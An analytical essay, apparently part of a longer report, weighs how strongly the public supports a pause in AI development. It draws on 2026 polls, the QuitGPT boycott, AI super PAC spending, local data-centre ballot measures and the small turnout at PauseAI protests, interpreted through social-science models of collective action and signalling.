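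Americans are using AI more, even though a growing share expect it to do them more harm than good. In March 2026, 51% told the Quinnipiac University Poll that they had used AI to research something they were curious about, up from 37% in April 2025. The share who had used it to analyse data rose from 17% to 27%. Over the same period, the share who thought AI would do more harm than good in their daily lives rose from 44% to 55%. In the 2026 poll, 27% said they had never used AI, so at least 28% of Americans must have used it and expected it to do them more harm than good. The same calculation for 2025 gives a minimum of 11%.

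Worry does not seem to keep people away from AI. Rutgers reports that 48% of daily users were worried about it in the summer of 2026, compared with 50% of all adults. If worried people avoided AI, daily users should be much less worried than everyone else. Daily use might also make people more worried, which would hide some avoidance, but there is no sign of a large boycott by worried people.

Some AI users have little choice. Rutgers found that 44% of employed adults use AI for work and 31% say their job requires it, or roughly seven in ten of those who use it at work. For these workers, giving up AI could mean looking for another job.

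People can use AI and favour a pause without contradicting themselves, even if they are free to stop using it. A pause would bind every company, but all of them would keep developing AI if one person stopped using it. Similarly, someone can support a lower speed limit and still keep up with traffic, because driving slowly alone would be inconvenient and would not make the road safer.

This defence is weaker for people who pay. A subscriber paying $20 a month gives an AI company $240 a year, some of which may help fund the next model. The effect is tiny, but so is that of a $240 donation to a campaign. A subscriber who also donates $50 a year to a group working for a pause gives almost five times as much to a company working against it. They may still be sincere, but they value the tool's convenience more than whatever difference $240 could make.

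It isn't clear whether free users of ChatGPT would hurt or help OpenAI by quitting. One commenter on *Bregman makes a strong case for boycotting Chat GPT*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, pointed out that a free user who leaves saves OpenAI the cost of answering their questions but may also make investors less confident in the company.

### The ChatGPT boycott

QuitGPT, the largest consumer campaign against an AI company in 2026, urged people to leave ChatGPT over OpenAI's deal with the Pentagon. In early March, Farrant (2026) reported in *'Cancel ChatGPT'* that the campaign claimed more than 1.5 million people had "taken action". The claim later rose to 2.5 million, according to FOX 4's *Boycott movement against ChatGPT grows amid OpenAI's Pentagon deal*.

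Both figures come from the campaign, and they count people who pledged to stop using ChatGPT or only shared the boycott on social media, as well as people who cancelled a subscription. The forum commenter noticed that visitors to QuitGPT's website could tick several boxes, only one of which said they had cancelled, and that the counter seemed to include anyone who had ticked any box. The technology site TechRounder quotes the campaign describing its total as an estimate based on website signatures, social media shares and "credible app usage data".

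Even if all 2.5 million had left, they would have made up less than 0.3% of ChatGPT's more than 900 million weekly users. Those who switched to another company's chatbot would have given up very little and moved their money to another AI developer. Joining the boycott is not evidence that someone supports a pause, though boycotters may well support one.

### Money

Groups campaigning for a pause or a ban are small. ControlAI had fewer than 15 staff in 2025 and described its budget as small compared with the scale of the problem. The two biggest AI political groups had raised more than $200 million by the summer of 2026 and had spent at least $44 million on 40 candidates for Congress, according to CNBC's *What AI companies want for the millions they’re spending on elections* (2026). Both groups are networks of super PACs, which can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections if they don't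 coordinate with candidates.

Leading the Future, which got much of its money from an OpenAI executive and investors in the company, opposes strict regulation, while Public First supports it. The two networks spent $50.7 million in the primaries, according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), which summarises an investigation by The Intercept. They spent $21.3 million of that, about 42%, supporting or opposing one candidate, Alex Bores, who had written an AI regulation bill in the New York State Assembly and was running for Congress.

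This money is weak evidence of what the public wants. A $10 million donation can be a sensible investment for the few companies and investors that could gain or lose billions from AI policy. The public could in principle match them easily, since $200 million is less than $1.20 for each of the 170 million adults who would favour a pause if the Future of Life Institute's survey is right. But each of those people would have to find a group, trust it and expect others to give too. That they haven't done so is some evidence that they don't feel strongly, but better evidence that they are poorly organised.

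### The data centre ballots

On 3 November 2026, voters in dozens of American towns and counties voted on measures about data centres, which are part of the AI industry. CNBC counted 41 local measures in 10 states, according to Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). Voters sided against data centres in 40 of them, Bonatesta (2026) reports in *Voters favored limiting data center development* for the election website Ballotpedia. They approved 27 measures that limited or opposed data centres and rejected 13 that would have helped or endorsed them.

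| What the measure would do | Number | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Ban all data centres | 5 | Passed |
| Ban most data centres, or only large ones | 12 | Passed |
| Halt development for six months | 3 | Passed |
| Set zoning rules for areas that had none | 2 | Passed |
| Require voters' approval for certain large projects | 2 | Passed |
| Require financial guarantees from developers seeking tax breaks | 1 | Passed |
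| Express opposition, without legal force | 2 | Passed |
| Express support, without legal force | 7 | Failed |
| Rezone land so that data centres could go there | 4 | Failed |
| Allow data centres on a particular site | 1 | Failed |
| Uphold terms for a village's talks with a data centre company | 1 | Failed |
| Require a review of certain developments (Harwood, North Dakota) | 1 | Failed, the only win for data centres |

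Ohio held 21 of the votes on data centre measures (Trapnell, 2026, *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states*). Conneaut, Defiance, Oregon and Sunbury banned data centres that use more than 25 megawatts. All six local measures that Ballotpedia had recorded earlier in the year also went against data centres.

Towns tend to hold such votes after a project has caused a dispute, and four of the measures concerned land in one place, Wilmington, Ohio. The near-unanimous result therefore does not mean that almost every American town would vote the same way. But these voters made real decisions, since all but nine of the measures were legally binding.

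### What did voters give up?

A data centre can bring a town jobs, investment, new infrastructure and substantial property tax. In Janesville, Wisconsin, any development costing more than $450 million on a former General Motors site now needs voters' approval. If a $450 million project paid property tax at 1% of its cost, it would bring in $4.5 million a year, or about $70 for each of the city's roughly 65,000 residents.

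A voter in a city that size has far more influence than someone answering a national poll. If 25,000 people vote and each is equally likely to go either way, the chance that one more vote decides the result is about 1 in 200. Multiplying that by $70 gives an expected cost of 35 cents a year, more than a thousand times the fiftieth of a cent in the earlier national pause example. The chance falls steeply if one side has a clear lead, but people in a small place still have more reason to think about what they would lose.

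The real loss may be smaller than these sums, because towns often offer developers tax breaks and most of the jobs are construction jobs that end when the building opens. Voters in Perry, Ohio, were wary enough of tax breaks to demand financial guarantees from companies that seek them.

Many people who voted against local data centres probably thought they were saving money. When Quinnipiac asked opponents of a local data centre about three possible reasons, 72% cited electricity costs, 64% water use and 41% noise. Supporters were given a different list, from which 77% chose jobs and 53% tax revenue. A voter who expects a data centre to bring a higher electricity bill and little else makes no sacrifice by rejecting it.

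### Why these votes are weak evidence for a pause

Bills, water and noise are reasons to object to any large industrial site. In Grove City, Ohio, voters must now approve any development, whatever its purpose, that covers more than 50 acres, draws more than 20 megawatts or uses more than 500,000 gallons of water a day. *Data centers were on the ballot, and voters sent unmistakable message* (Betz, 2026) also mentions land use and local control among voters' concerns. Someone with these objections might not mind if the same company trained the same model in another state.

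People who fear superintelligence do not necessarily oppose data centres. ControlAI does not support moratoriums on data centres, because it thinks such moratoriums fail to deal with the risk of extinction. Voters in Maine approved three six-month halts, the same length as the pause that the 2023 open letter demanded, but these halts stop data-centre construction in three places and do not stop AI training elsewhere.

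Fear of AI may still have influenced some votes. Quinnipiac's list of reasons for opposing a data centre included none about AI itself, so the poll could not detect this motive. The AI Policy Institute's offer of AI guardrails also won over some opponents of local data centres, which suggests they cared about more than water and noise.

Votes against data centers could slow AI down whatever the voters' motives. If enough places refuse them, companies will have to build in less convenient locations or wait longer for computing power. Campaigners for a pause could then benefit from a movement that mostly wants something else, but they couldn't count on its support if companies offered to pay the electricity bills.

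### Did AI change how people voted?

Support for a pause matters more to politicians if the issue is salient, meaning that it affects how people vote. In the poll Jain described, only 6% of registered voters named AI as one of their top two issues. In the midterms, about four in ten voters named the economy as the most important issue and about three in ten named the state of democracy, according to PBS News' *AP Voter Poll* (2026). The remaining three in ten or so were split among all other issues, including immigration and AI. *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm* (Saad, 2026) reports that the economy, healthcare and the war with Iran were the leading concerns in Gallup's ranking before the election.

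A small group can still decide a close race. If 6% of voters chose a candidate because of AI, and four in five of them preferred the one who wants stricter limits, that candidate would gain 4.8 points and the opponent 1.2. If everyone else split evenly, the candidate who wants stricter limits would win by 3.6 points. But people who name AI as one of their top two issues don't necessarily vote on it, so the real effect would probably be smaller.

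Sherrod Brown, the best-known candidate to campaign on the issue, won his Senate race in Ohio. Brown, a Democrat, made data centres a central theme of his campaign and called his Republican opponent, Jon Husted, "the face of data centers". Chow (2026), in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, credits anger over data centres with helping Democrats in several important races. But Democrats did well almost everywhere, winning control of Congress and gaining, by Bonatesta's count on 5 November, a net 262 seats in state legislatures, so Brown might have won without mentioning data centres. He also campaigned against data centres rather than for a pause in AI development.

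Bores, whose bill was about AI, lost the Democratic primary in June to Micah Lasher. His defeat is hard to interpret because the super PACs spent heavily on the race. Bores told The Intercept that their spending "really served to elevate the issue of AI".

Candidates backed by the AI industry did badly in November. *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that most Republicans backed by AI super PACs lost. Public First called the results "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts", but it had an interest in saying so, and many Republicans without AI money also lost. *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026) found that the side backed by cryptocurrency and AI companies lost nine of the first 12 competitive races called. Much of that side's money probably came from cryptocurrency firms, since The Intercept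 found that only 5% of AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general election races.

Leading the Future's restraint may be better evidence of how much voters care about AI than the election results are. By 26 October it had spent only $7.4 million on the general election and still had $34 million in cash. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) describes AI super PACs changing tactics as they faced a backlash from both parties. They may have decided that voters would punish a candidate for taking their help, or that money has more effect in primaries, where fewer people vote.

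## How large are the protests, and why do so few sympathisers join?

The largest protest for an AI pause so far took place in London in November 2026 and drew between several hundred and 1,000 people. Most others have drawn a few dozen. These counts are rough because they come mainly from organisers or reporters' quick estimates, but even allowing for any plausible error, none of these was a mass protest.

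### Turnout since 2023

Two people took part in PauseAI's first British protest, outside Google DeepMind's London office in 2023 (Foot, 2026, *Extinction fear boost for Pause AI*). Alistair Stewart organised it, and Joseph Miller, who now directs PauseAI UK, attended. In May that year, a reporter found five members outside Microsoft's lobbying office (Volpicelli, 2023, *The rag-tag group trying to pause AI in Brussels*). In October, 30 to 40 people protested in San Francisco. Growth was slow after that. Miller writes in *One year of PauseAI UK* that until about the spring of 2025, the British group's largest protest had fewer than 50 people.

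On 28 February 2026, PauseAI and Pull the Plug marched past the London offices of OpenAI, Meta and Google. Transformer's *'Scream if you want to move slower!'* gives an estimate of 300 people at the peak and Pull the Plug's figure of 500 for the whole day, including a discussion meeting afterwards. Both may be right. Replying to a critic of *One year of PauseAI UK*, Miller said that the group's figures usually give the most people present at one moment, and that this crowd was too large for anyone to see all at once.

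Foot reports that in September, after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, tens of thousands of people signed up to the campaign within days, and the group protested outside Downing Street. Crowds in San Francisco stayed small. Torrez reported about two dozen people outside the Dreamforce conference that week, and KQED reported about the same number outside OpenAI on 20 October, fewer than had protested in the city three years earlier.

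The October protest was part of a walkout that Irreplaceable organised in 50 places. News 12's *Students across New York join nationwide ‘AI freeze’ walkout* (2026) reports that dozens of students walked out at SUNY Purchase, a state university campus north of New York City. If each of the 50 places drew between 24 and 100 people, the national total was between 1,200 and 5,000.

Mills puts attendance at PauseAI's 21 November rally at about 1,000 but doesn't say where it took place. The next day, the Turkish news agency Anadolu Ajansı reported in *İngiltere'de yüzlerce eylemci yapay zekaya yönelik daha sert düzenlemeler istedi* that hundreds of people had marched with PauseAI from the BBC to Downing Street. The two reports almost certainly describe the same event. PauseAI called the rally its largest yet, so the higher figure may come from PauseAI.

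Two more marches followed on 5 December. Hundreds of people marched with Pull the Plug and Extinction Rebellion in London, and several hundred marched with PauseAI's Swedish branch in Stockholm, according to Techkoll's *Flera hundra demonstrerade i Stockholm för paus i AI-utvecklingen* (2026), an AI-written summary of Swedish press reports.

| Date | Place | Main demand | Turnout | Who counted | Source |
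|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | London, Google DeepMind | Pause | 2 | A participant | Foot |
| 23 May 2023 | Brussels, Microsoft | Pause | 5 | Reporter | Volpicelli |
| 21 Oct 2023 | San Francisco | Pause | 30–40 | A participant | Online comment |
| June 2025 | London, Google DeepMind | That Google keep its safety promises | A few dozen, or about 75 | Reporter; a critic of PauseAI | Transformer; *One year of PauseAI UK* |
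| 28 Feb 2026 | London, King's Cross | Pause, and curbs on present harms | 300 at peak, 500 over the day | Organisers | Transformer |
| 17 Sept 2026 | San Francisco, Dreamforce | An end to the AI race | About two dozen | Reporter | Torrez |
| 20 Oct 2026 | San Francisco, OpenAI | Freeze and regulation | About two dozen | Reporter | KQED |
| 20 Oct 2026 | SUNY Purchase | Freeze and regulation | Dozens | Reporter | News 12 |
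| 21 Nov 2026 | London | Pause | Hundreds, or about 1,000 | Reporter; probably PauseAI | Anadolu Ajansı; Mills |
| 5 Dec 2026 | London | Regulation | Hundreds | Reporter | Mills |
| 5 Dec 2026 | Stockholm | Pause | Several hundred | Swedish press | Techkoll |

### Who came for a pause?

Some of these people marched for something other than a pause. Pull the Plug advertised the London march of 5 December on a page titled *Sign Up to March Against The Machines*, which calls for "greater democratic oversight and regulation" and lists misinformation, surveillance and environmental damage among its reasons. The page doesn't call for a pause, so the London march doesn't belong in a count of pause protests, though the Stockholm march on the same day does.

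The February march is harder to classify. PauseAI (2026) announced it as a demand that the heads of AI companies publicly back a pause. Pull the Plug wanted binding citizens' assemblies, in which ordinary people would decide how AI should be developed. Estimates of PauseAI's share of the crowd range from a quarter to over half, and Miller noted that many people came for both groups. One protester, who came with two other picture-book authors and illustrators, had spent six hours making a flag that called AI "the thief of everything". That was a real sacrifice, but the protester was worried about AI companies taking artists' work, which a pause on new models would not stop.

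### A mass protest for comparison

On 18 October 2025, the No Kings protests against President Trump drew about 5 million people by cautious estimates, and nearly 7 million by the organisers' count, to some 2,700 sites across the United States. The lower figure works out to about 1,850 people per site. Irreplaceable's walkout had about one-fiftieth as many sites and far fewer people at each.

More than half of American adults, or roughly 145 million people, disapproved of Trump at the time, so at least one in 30 of them marched. If 170 million adults favour a pause, as the Future of Life Institute's survey implies, even 5,000 protesters would be only one in 34,000 of them. London has also had much larger marches than PauseAI's. *More Than 250,000 March in London in Solidarity With Palestinians* (Keenan, 2026) describes one in October 2026, six weeks before PauseAI's rally. The report comes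 from an outlet sympathetic to the marchers, but even half the reported number would be far larger than PauseAI's crowd.

### From sympathy to the street

In *Potentials, Networks, Motivations, and Barriers* (1987), the social scientists Bert Klandermans and Dirk Oegema studied how a movement loses potential participants before a protest. They interviewed a little over 100 residents of a community near Amsterdam before and after a demonstration in The Hague on 29 October 1983. About 550,000 people took part, protesting against the planned deployment of American cruise missiles in the Netherlands.

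They divided taking part in the protest into four steps. A person has to sympathise with the cause, be within reach of the campaign (for example, through a poster, a newspaper or a friend), want to go, and overcome obstacles such as illness or work on the day.

| Step | Share of residents left | Share kept from the step before |
|---|---|---|
| Sympathetic | 74% | 74% |
| Reached | 59% | 80% |
| Motivated | 10% | 17% |
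| Present | 4% | 40% |

The largest drop in numbers came between hearing about the demonstration and wanting to go. The 4% who took part were only about five people in this small sample, but national turnout was also close to 4% of the Dutch population. Even a very successful demonstration therefore attracted only about one sympathiser in 18. If a pause movement did equally well in the United States, more than 9 million people would turn out.

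Nobody has done the same study for an AI protest. We can make a rough calculation for Britain if we assume that half of its roughly 55 million adults would back a pause, and that the "tens of thousands" who signed up with PauseAI in September were 50,000 people. The group then had direct contact with about one sympathiser in 550, whereas the Dutch peace movement reached four in five. If 1,000 people marched in November, that was 2% of those who had signed up. In the Dutch community, about 7% of the sympathisers whom the campaign reached went to the demonstration. On these figures, the share of sympathisers reached was about 400 times smaller for PauseAI, while the share of those reached who went on to protest was only three or four times smaller.

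The comparison probably exaggerates the problem of reach, because Dutch sympathisers counted as reached even if they had only seen a poster. If 5 million British sympathisers heard about PauseAI's march, only one in 5,000 of them went, and motivation was the bigger problem. That many people probably heard about PauseAI's warnings in September, but they may not have heard when and where the march was.

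Miller's account also suggests that turnout depends partly on how many people the organisers reach. He wrote that a protest in February 2025 was unusually small because he was busy and put much less work into organising it, and that in his experience turnout always rises with that work. At the time of his post, the British operation cost about £100,000 a year. It had about 20 volunteers who gave more than three hours a month behind the scenes, and perhaps 100 people who would fairly reliably come to events when asked.

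Obstacles on the day seem to matter least. For the February 2026 march, 227 people registered with PauseAI, and about 150 came if PauseAI's supporters made up half the crowd. Just over 100 registered for the June 2025 protest, and about 75 came by the critic's estimate. On these estimates, about two-thirds or more of the people who registered came, compared with 40% of those who told the Dutch researchers they meant to go. Registering takes more effort than telling an interviewer you plan to go, so people who register are probably more determined.

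Low salience also reduces turnout, but it can't by itself explain crowds this small. Six percent of voters put AI among their top two issues. If the same share of all American adults do, that is about 16 million people. If one in 100 of them protested, the crowd would be 160,000, at least 30 times the likely size of the October walkout.

### Leaving it to others

In *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), the economist Mancur Olson argued that a large group whose members all want the same thing will often fail to work for it. Each member benefits if the effort succeeds, whether or not they helped, and one person's help makes almost no difference. People who consider only their own interests will therefore leave the work to others, which economists call free-riding.

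Suppose someone values a pause at $100,000, the value of avoiding a 1% risk of death under Jones's method, and a day's protest would cost them $100 in fares and lost time. Going is in their own interest only if their attendance raises the chance of a pause by more than one in 1,000. If it raises the chance by one in ten million, their expected benefit is one cent.

Caring about other people changes this calculation, as it does for answering a poll. If a pause is worth $100,000 to each of 340 million Americans, someone who gives strangers a thousandth of the weight they give themselves gets about $3,400 of value from marching, at a cost of $100. Free-riding alone can explain why supporters who accept these figures stay home only if they care about strangers even less than that. More likely, supporters who stay home doubt that marching changes policy at all, or have never thought about going.

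Free-riding is also a problem for every other public cause. Opponents of Trump could have left the No Kings protests to others, but millions went. Olson's theory helps explain why most sympathisers of any cause stay at home, but it doesn't explain why AI protests are so much smaller than other protests.

Olson thought large groups could overcome free-riding by offering something that only participants get. PauseAI UK does this with conferences. Miller writes that people sign up for a conference or a speaker much more readily than for a protest, so the group holds conferences and protests around the same time and invites people to both. It also runs social events to keep members involved.

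Small groups whose members each have a lot to gain or lose find it easier to organise. Miller wants PauseAI to become as persistent as the American sugar lobby, and quotes a politician whose phone "did not stop ringing for the next five weeks" when the industry felt threatened. But those callers thought they might lose their jobs. PauseAI needs similar persistence from people who face a less immediate danger and share it with everyone else. Miller hopes for 10,000 dedicated volunteers, or about 15 in each parliamentary constituency. He put the group's chance of finding them before AI transforms the world at 20% with its present staff and about 50% with ten employees.

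Cantoni, Yang and colleagues found direct evidence of free-riding in *Protests as Strategic Games* (2019). They asked students in Hong Kong how many fellow students they expected at a pro-democracy march in 2016, then told a randomly chosen group how many were planning to go. Students who learned that more people planned to go than they had expected became less likely to go themselves. If AI sympathisers react the same way, organisers who predict a large turnout may reduce attendance.

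### Waiting for company

In other situations, people join because others have joined. The sociologist Mark Granovetter modelled this in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978) by giving each person a threshold, the number of others who must already be taking part before that person will join.

In a hypothetical crowd of 100 people, each person joins a riot once a certain number of others are rioting, and these thresholds run 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 99. The person with threshold 0 starts alone, the person with threshold 1 joins, then the person with threshold 2, and so on until all 100 are rioting. If the person with threshold 1 had a threshold of 2 instead, nobody would join the first person, and the riot would end with one rioter. Someone comparing the two crowds would conclude that the first was full of radicals and the second was peaceful, though they differ only in one person's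 threshold.

Granovetter found similar jumps in less artificial crowds. Suppose the thresholds follow a bell curve with an average of 25. If their standard deviation, a measure of spread, is 12, only about four of the 100 people join, but if it is 13, almost everyone does. The average person is equally willing in both crowds, but the second has enough people who will join early to bring in the others.

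PauseAI's first protest in London fits the model well. Stewart would have gone alone, and Miller needed one other person. PauseAI still has members who don't seem to need a crowd. Huck's *The people fighting back against an AI future* profiles Laiba Rehman, an astrophysics student who put a degree on hold to volunteer and helped organise an emergency protest after Coxon resigned. There may also be people who would join a march of 10,000 but feel conspicuous in a march of 300.

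Neither a poll on whether people favour a pause nor a head count at a protest can measure these thresholds. If Granovetter is right, a small crowd is weak evidence that sympathisers don't care. But his model is no reason to assume that many more people would join if others did, since a crowd of one would also form if the other 99 people in a square would never join.

The Hong Kong students, by contrast, became less willing to join as the expected crowd grew. Both reactions probably exist. Someone who wants to make a difference may stay away once enough others are going, while someone who fears looking foolish needs others there. The second reaction seems more relevant to this movement, because its crowds are too small for anyone to think they are already big enough.

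### Changing minds and getting people to act

More evidence about AI's dangers might draw bigger crowds if arguments that change attitudes also change behaviour. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) tested whether they do in two experiments with 14,779 British adults. AI models tried to persuade people to sign one of eight real petitions, on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare, in conversations that lasted about seven minutes on average. People counted as signing only if they went to a separate website and gave their name and email address.

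The conversations raised the share of people who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second, compared with conversations on neutral topics. But the approaches that most increased support for a petition were not the ones that most increased signing. The correlation between the two effects was 0.05 across 15 combinations of model and approach in the first experiment, and 0.18 across eight strategies in the second. A correlation of 0 would mean that the effects were unrelated, and 1 that they rose and fell together perfectly.

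Giving people facts about the issue was among the best ways to change their attitudes but the worst of the eight ways to get signatures, raising the signing rate by 16.2 points. Helping people plan how they would act raised it by 21.2 points, and a mixture of all the strategies raised it by 23.7. Attitudes changed mainly among people who had not supported the petition, while the extra signatures came mainly from people who already had.

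People's opinions may still influence what they do, because these correlations compare strategies rather than people. The correlations are also imprecise because there were so few strategies. The usual formula gives a range of about −0.5 to 0.55 for the true correlation in the first experiment. Signing a petition is also much easier than attending a march, and none of the petitions was about AI.

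Still, the experiments suggest that a campaign could raise support for a pause in the polls without bringing many more people to protests, and that asking existing supporters to act may be more productive. PauseAI UK already focuses on the latter. Miller writes that other organisations and AI progress will worry people, and that the group's job is to turn existing worry into action.

### Why sympathisers keep away from PauseAI

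In online discussions, people who take the risk of extinction seriously have given many reasons for not joining PauseAI. Most of them know far more about AI than the average poll respondent, so their reasons may not be typical of the public. But they are the group that PauseAI has most clearly reached, and they have chosen not to join.

Many think a pause is politically impossible. On this view, AI safety campaigners have little influence and should use it to persuade companies to adopt better safeguards, rather than make a demand that gets them excluded from discussions. Others doubt that a pause would help. One feared it would push research into secret military programmes, where nobody could study its safety. Another thought PauseAI's proposed limits would cover systems that even many pessimists consider harmless.

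PauseAI's supporters reply that a pause looks impossible partly because so few people ask for one in public. They also see preparing for a pause as a useful fallback. According to Miller's post, the group also supports smaller measures, such as making developers more liable for harm, so it doesn't treat every step short of a pause as a defeat. This is a good answer to people who call the group too rigid, but it doesn't address the objection that a pause would make AI more dangerous.

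Embarrassment also discourages sympathisers from joining, which helps to keep the protests small. Larger crowds might make joining less embarrassing. One sympathiser admitted that research and long policy reports feel prestigious, while protesting feels low in status and a little silly. This person supported PauseAI anyway, but suspected that others who felt the same way did not.

Some sympathisers are put off by the other protesters. One first-time protester at the February march believed that superintelligence would kill everyone but was otherwise optimistic about AI. At the march, they heard speeches against monopolies and nuclear power, and a chant telling "techbros" to get back in the basement. Afterwards they did not want to support a general campaign against big technology companies, and said they would probably avoid joint marches with groups they disliked.

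The organisers had expected disagreement. Maxime Fournes, who leads PauseAI internationally, told the crowd that people with different concerns had "all arrived at the same conclusion: slow down". A full-time volunteer replied to the first-time protester that the march was aimed at the public, journalists and politicians rather than at readers of AI safety forums. The volunteer added that joining forces had increased turnout without diluting the message much. That reply is reasonable if the newcomers outnumber the people who leave, but nobody has counted either group.

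PauseAI cannot satisfy everyone who favours a pause. As one critic observed, any organisation has to choose its tactics, allies and demands, and each choice puts off some people who would tell a pollster they agree with the goal. The problem may be worse for a pause than for other causes because some supporters want less technology, while others want much more of it once it is safe.

### Do small protests grow into large ones?

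PauseAI lists 15 protests that it and others organised between May 2023 and February 2024. Participants disagreed from the start about what such small events could achieve. A commenter on *Tomorrow the largest AI safety protest ever* who went to the San Francisco protest of October 2023 guessed that 2,000 to 3,000 passers-by had noticed it, and thought most of its value would come from "growing into something much larger". Someone replied that most people would see the protest afterwards, in photographs and videos.

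One American organiser argued that small protests are the only way to get large ones. A sceptic said that campaigns against an internet copyright bill in the United States and a new railway station in Stuttgart began with big protests, without a long series of small ones first. The sceptic thought that media coverage and discussion come first, and that a movement that has stayed small for many months is unlikely to start growing. Another commenter answered that the Stuttgart protests had drawn on decades of environmental activism in southern Germany. This commenter added that Germany saw mass protests after the 2011 Fukushima nuclear accident because it already had a strong movement, while little happened in most other countries.

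Miller claimed that attendance at PauseAI UK's protests had doubled roughly every seven months. The critic of his post replied that the numbers of people who came specifically to support a pause looked more like 20, 20, 40 and 150 over two and a half years, which is growth but not clearly a steady doubling. Miller largely agreed and said he hadn't meant seven months as a precise figure.

The November march allows a partial check of the growth rate. The largest London crowd grew from about 300 in February to between 500 and 1,000 in November, which implies a doubling time of five to twelve months. Even if crowds doubled every seven months, a crowd of 1,000 would take almost six years to reach a million, the size Miller imagines forcing a British prime minister to negotiate.

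Miller's scenario therefore relies on a smaller AI catastrophe that would frighten millions of people into joining. The critic guessed that there was a 50% chance that steady growth would continue, a 10% chance of a big enough warning and a 10% chance that the government would then act, for a combined chance of 0.5%. Miller objected that a government would be much more likely to act after such a warning, and put the chance of the warning at 30%. If the government then acted half the time, the combined chance would be 7.5%.

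Coxon's resignation in September provides limited evidence of how a shock affects turnout. PauseAI UK, which had spent three years building its organisation, gained tens of thousands of sign-ups and held its largest march two months later. In San Francisco, where activists had also protested since 2023, about two dozen people came to each of the two autumn protests. The London march was probably on a Saturday, while the San Francisco protests were on a Thursday and a Tuesday, so the difference in turnout may be due as much to the day of the week as to the quality of the organising.

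## Does cheap support make the movement less credible?

A politician who sees 68% support in a poll and a few hundred people at a march has to guess how much voters care. The march is better evidence of conviction, because people who care little will say yes to a pollster but seldom give up a day. Economists call such an act a costly signal. It is informative only if the sacrifice puts off unconvinced people more than convinced ones. A march that ended with a free concert would still take up a day, but it would be weaker evidence because some people would come for the music.

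### One yes and one marcher

Suppose, using invented numbers, that 70% of people would say yes to a pause if the public cared deeply, and 60% would if it didn't. Similarly, 4% would march if the public cared deeply, and 0.2% would if it didn't. An observer who thinks the two possibilities equally likely learns that a randomly chosen person said yes, or that a randomly chosen person marched. By Bayes' rule, the observer should multiply the odds that the public cares deeply by the ratio of the two percentages for that action.

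| What the person did | If the public cares deeply | If it does not | Ratio | Observer's belief that the public cares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Said yes | 70% | 60% | 1.17 | 54% |
| Said no | 30% | 40% | 0.75 | 43% |
| Marched | 4% | 0.2% | 20 | 95% |
| Stayed at home | 96% | 99.8% | 0.96 | 49% |

A poll of 1,000 people could easily distinguish 70% support from 60% if the observer knew to expect one of those figures. In practice nobody knows what figures to expect, since support for a pause can change by 40 points depending on the alternative the question offers. Even if wording and sampling typically shifted a result by only 10 points, a poll showing 70% would raise the observer's belief from 50% to just 62%. Turnout is also hard to predict, but 4% is 20 times as large as 0.2%. If weather and organising typically tripled turnout or cut it to a third, a march by 4% of the public would still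 raise the belief from 50% to about 98%.

In the United States, 4% of adults is about 11 million people and 0.2% is about 530,000. No AI protest has come close to either figure, but a small crowd is weak evidence of indifference when the organisers have reached few people. The example assumes that everyone knew about the march. If only one person in 1,000 had heard of it, a deeply concerned public would send about 11,000 people, far fewer than an indifferent public would send if everyone had heard.

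### Who would have marched anyway?

In *A Signaling Model of Informative and Manipulative Political Action* (1993), the political scientist Susanne Lohmann models what a leader can learn from the size of a protest. Each person knows something about how well the present policy works. Extremists protest regardless of what they know, because they want to move the leader toward the policy they prefer. Moderates protest only if their own experience of the policy is bad enough to make protesting worth the trouble. The leader therefore subtracts the expected number of extremists from the crowd and changes the policy if enough people are left.

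A leader who expects 500 extremists learns little from a crowd of 600, but a lot from a crowd of 5,000. Moderates with mild complaints stay at home, so the leader never learns of those complaints. Lohmann later applied this reasoning to the Monday demonstrations in Leipzig, which grew from several thousand people in September 1989 to hundreds of thousands by early November. So many ordinary citizens joined that the East German government could not plausibly blame a few troublemakers.

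PauseAI UK has perhaps 100 people who reliably turn up, so most of the several hundred or more who marched in November were not regulars. On Lohmann's reasoning, politicians learned more from the newcomers' attendance than from the regulars'. But there were few newcomers, and most of them probably knew no more than the politicians about whether anyone could control superintelligence. Researchers inside AI companies know much more about that, so their actions are better evidence about the danger, though not about public opinion.

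### What politicians notice

In *Demonstrating Power* (2017), Ruud Wouters and Stefaan Walgrave tested how politicians react to protests. They showed elected Belgian politicians television news reports of a demonstration and varied four features that the sociologist Charles Tilly had thought important: how respectable the protesters seemed, how united they were, how many had come and how committed they were. The politicians then said how important the issue was, what position they took and what they intended to do.

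Size and unity had the most effect. The politicians' existing views also mattered a great deal, but the researchers found no evidence that these views changed how politicians responded to the features of the protest. Commitment was less persuasive than size, which is awkward for a small movement that hopes to make up for low numbers with sacrifice. The result also suggests that PauseAI's joint marches with other groups have a drawback, because they add people but make the demands less united. However, the experiment has the same weakness as a poll, because the politicians gave up nothing by stating their intentions.

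### Hunger strikes and arrests

In September 2025, Guido Reichstadter of Stop AI went without food for about a month outside Anthropic's San Francisco office, asking the company to stop racing to build more powerful AI. In London, Michaël Trazzi and Denys Sheremet went on hunger strike outside Google DeepMind. They wanted Demis Hassabis to say publicly that the company would halt frontier development if its rivals did too. Trazzi stopped after about a week because of his health, and Sheremet stopped after about two weeks.

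Neither company stopped. Hassabis later said he would support a pause if everyone else paused, which is close to what the London strikers had asked for, but there is no evidence that they changed his mind. A long hunger strike leaves little doubt that the striker is sincere, but observers can learn almost nothing from it about how many other people feel the same way. A politician using Lohmann's reasoning would count the strikers among those who would have protested anyway.

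Members of Stop AI risked jail by blocking the entrance to OpenAI's office. Police arrested several of them, and they faced criminal charges and months of court dates. They hoped to persuade a jury that the danger from AI justified the blockade. In November 2025, an investigator from the San Francisco Public Defender's office walked on stage during a talk by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and handed over a subpoena for him to testify at the trial. The subpoena got the group more press coverage than most of its blockades had.

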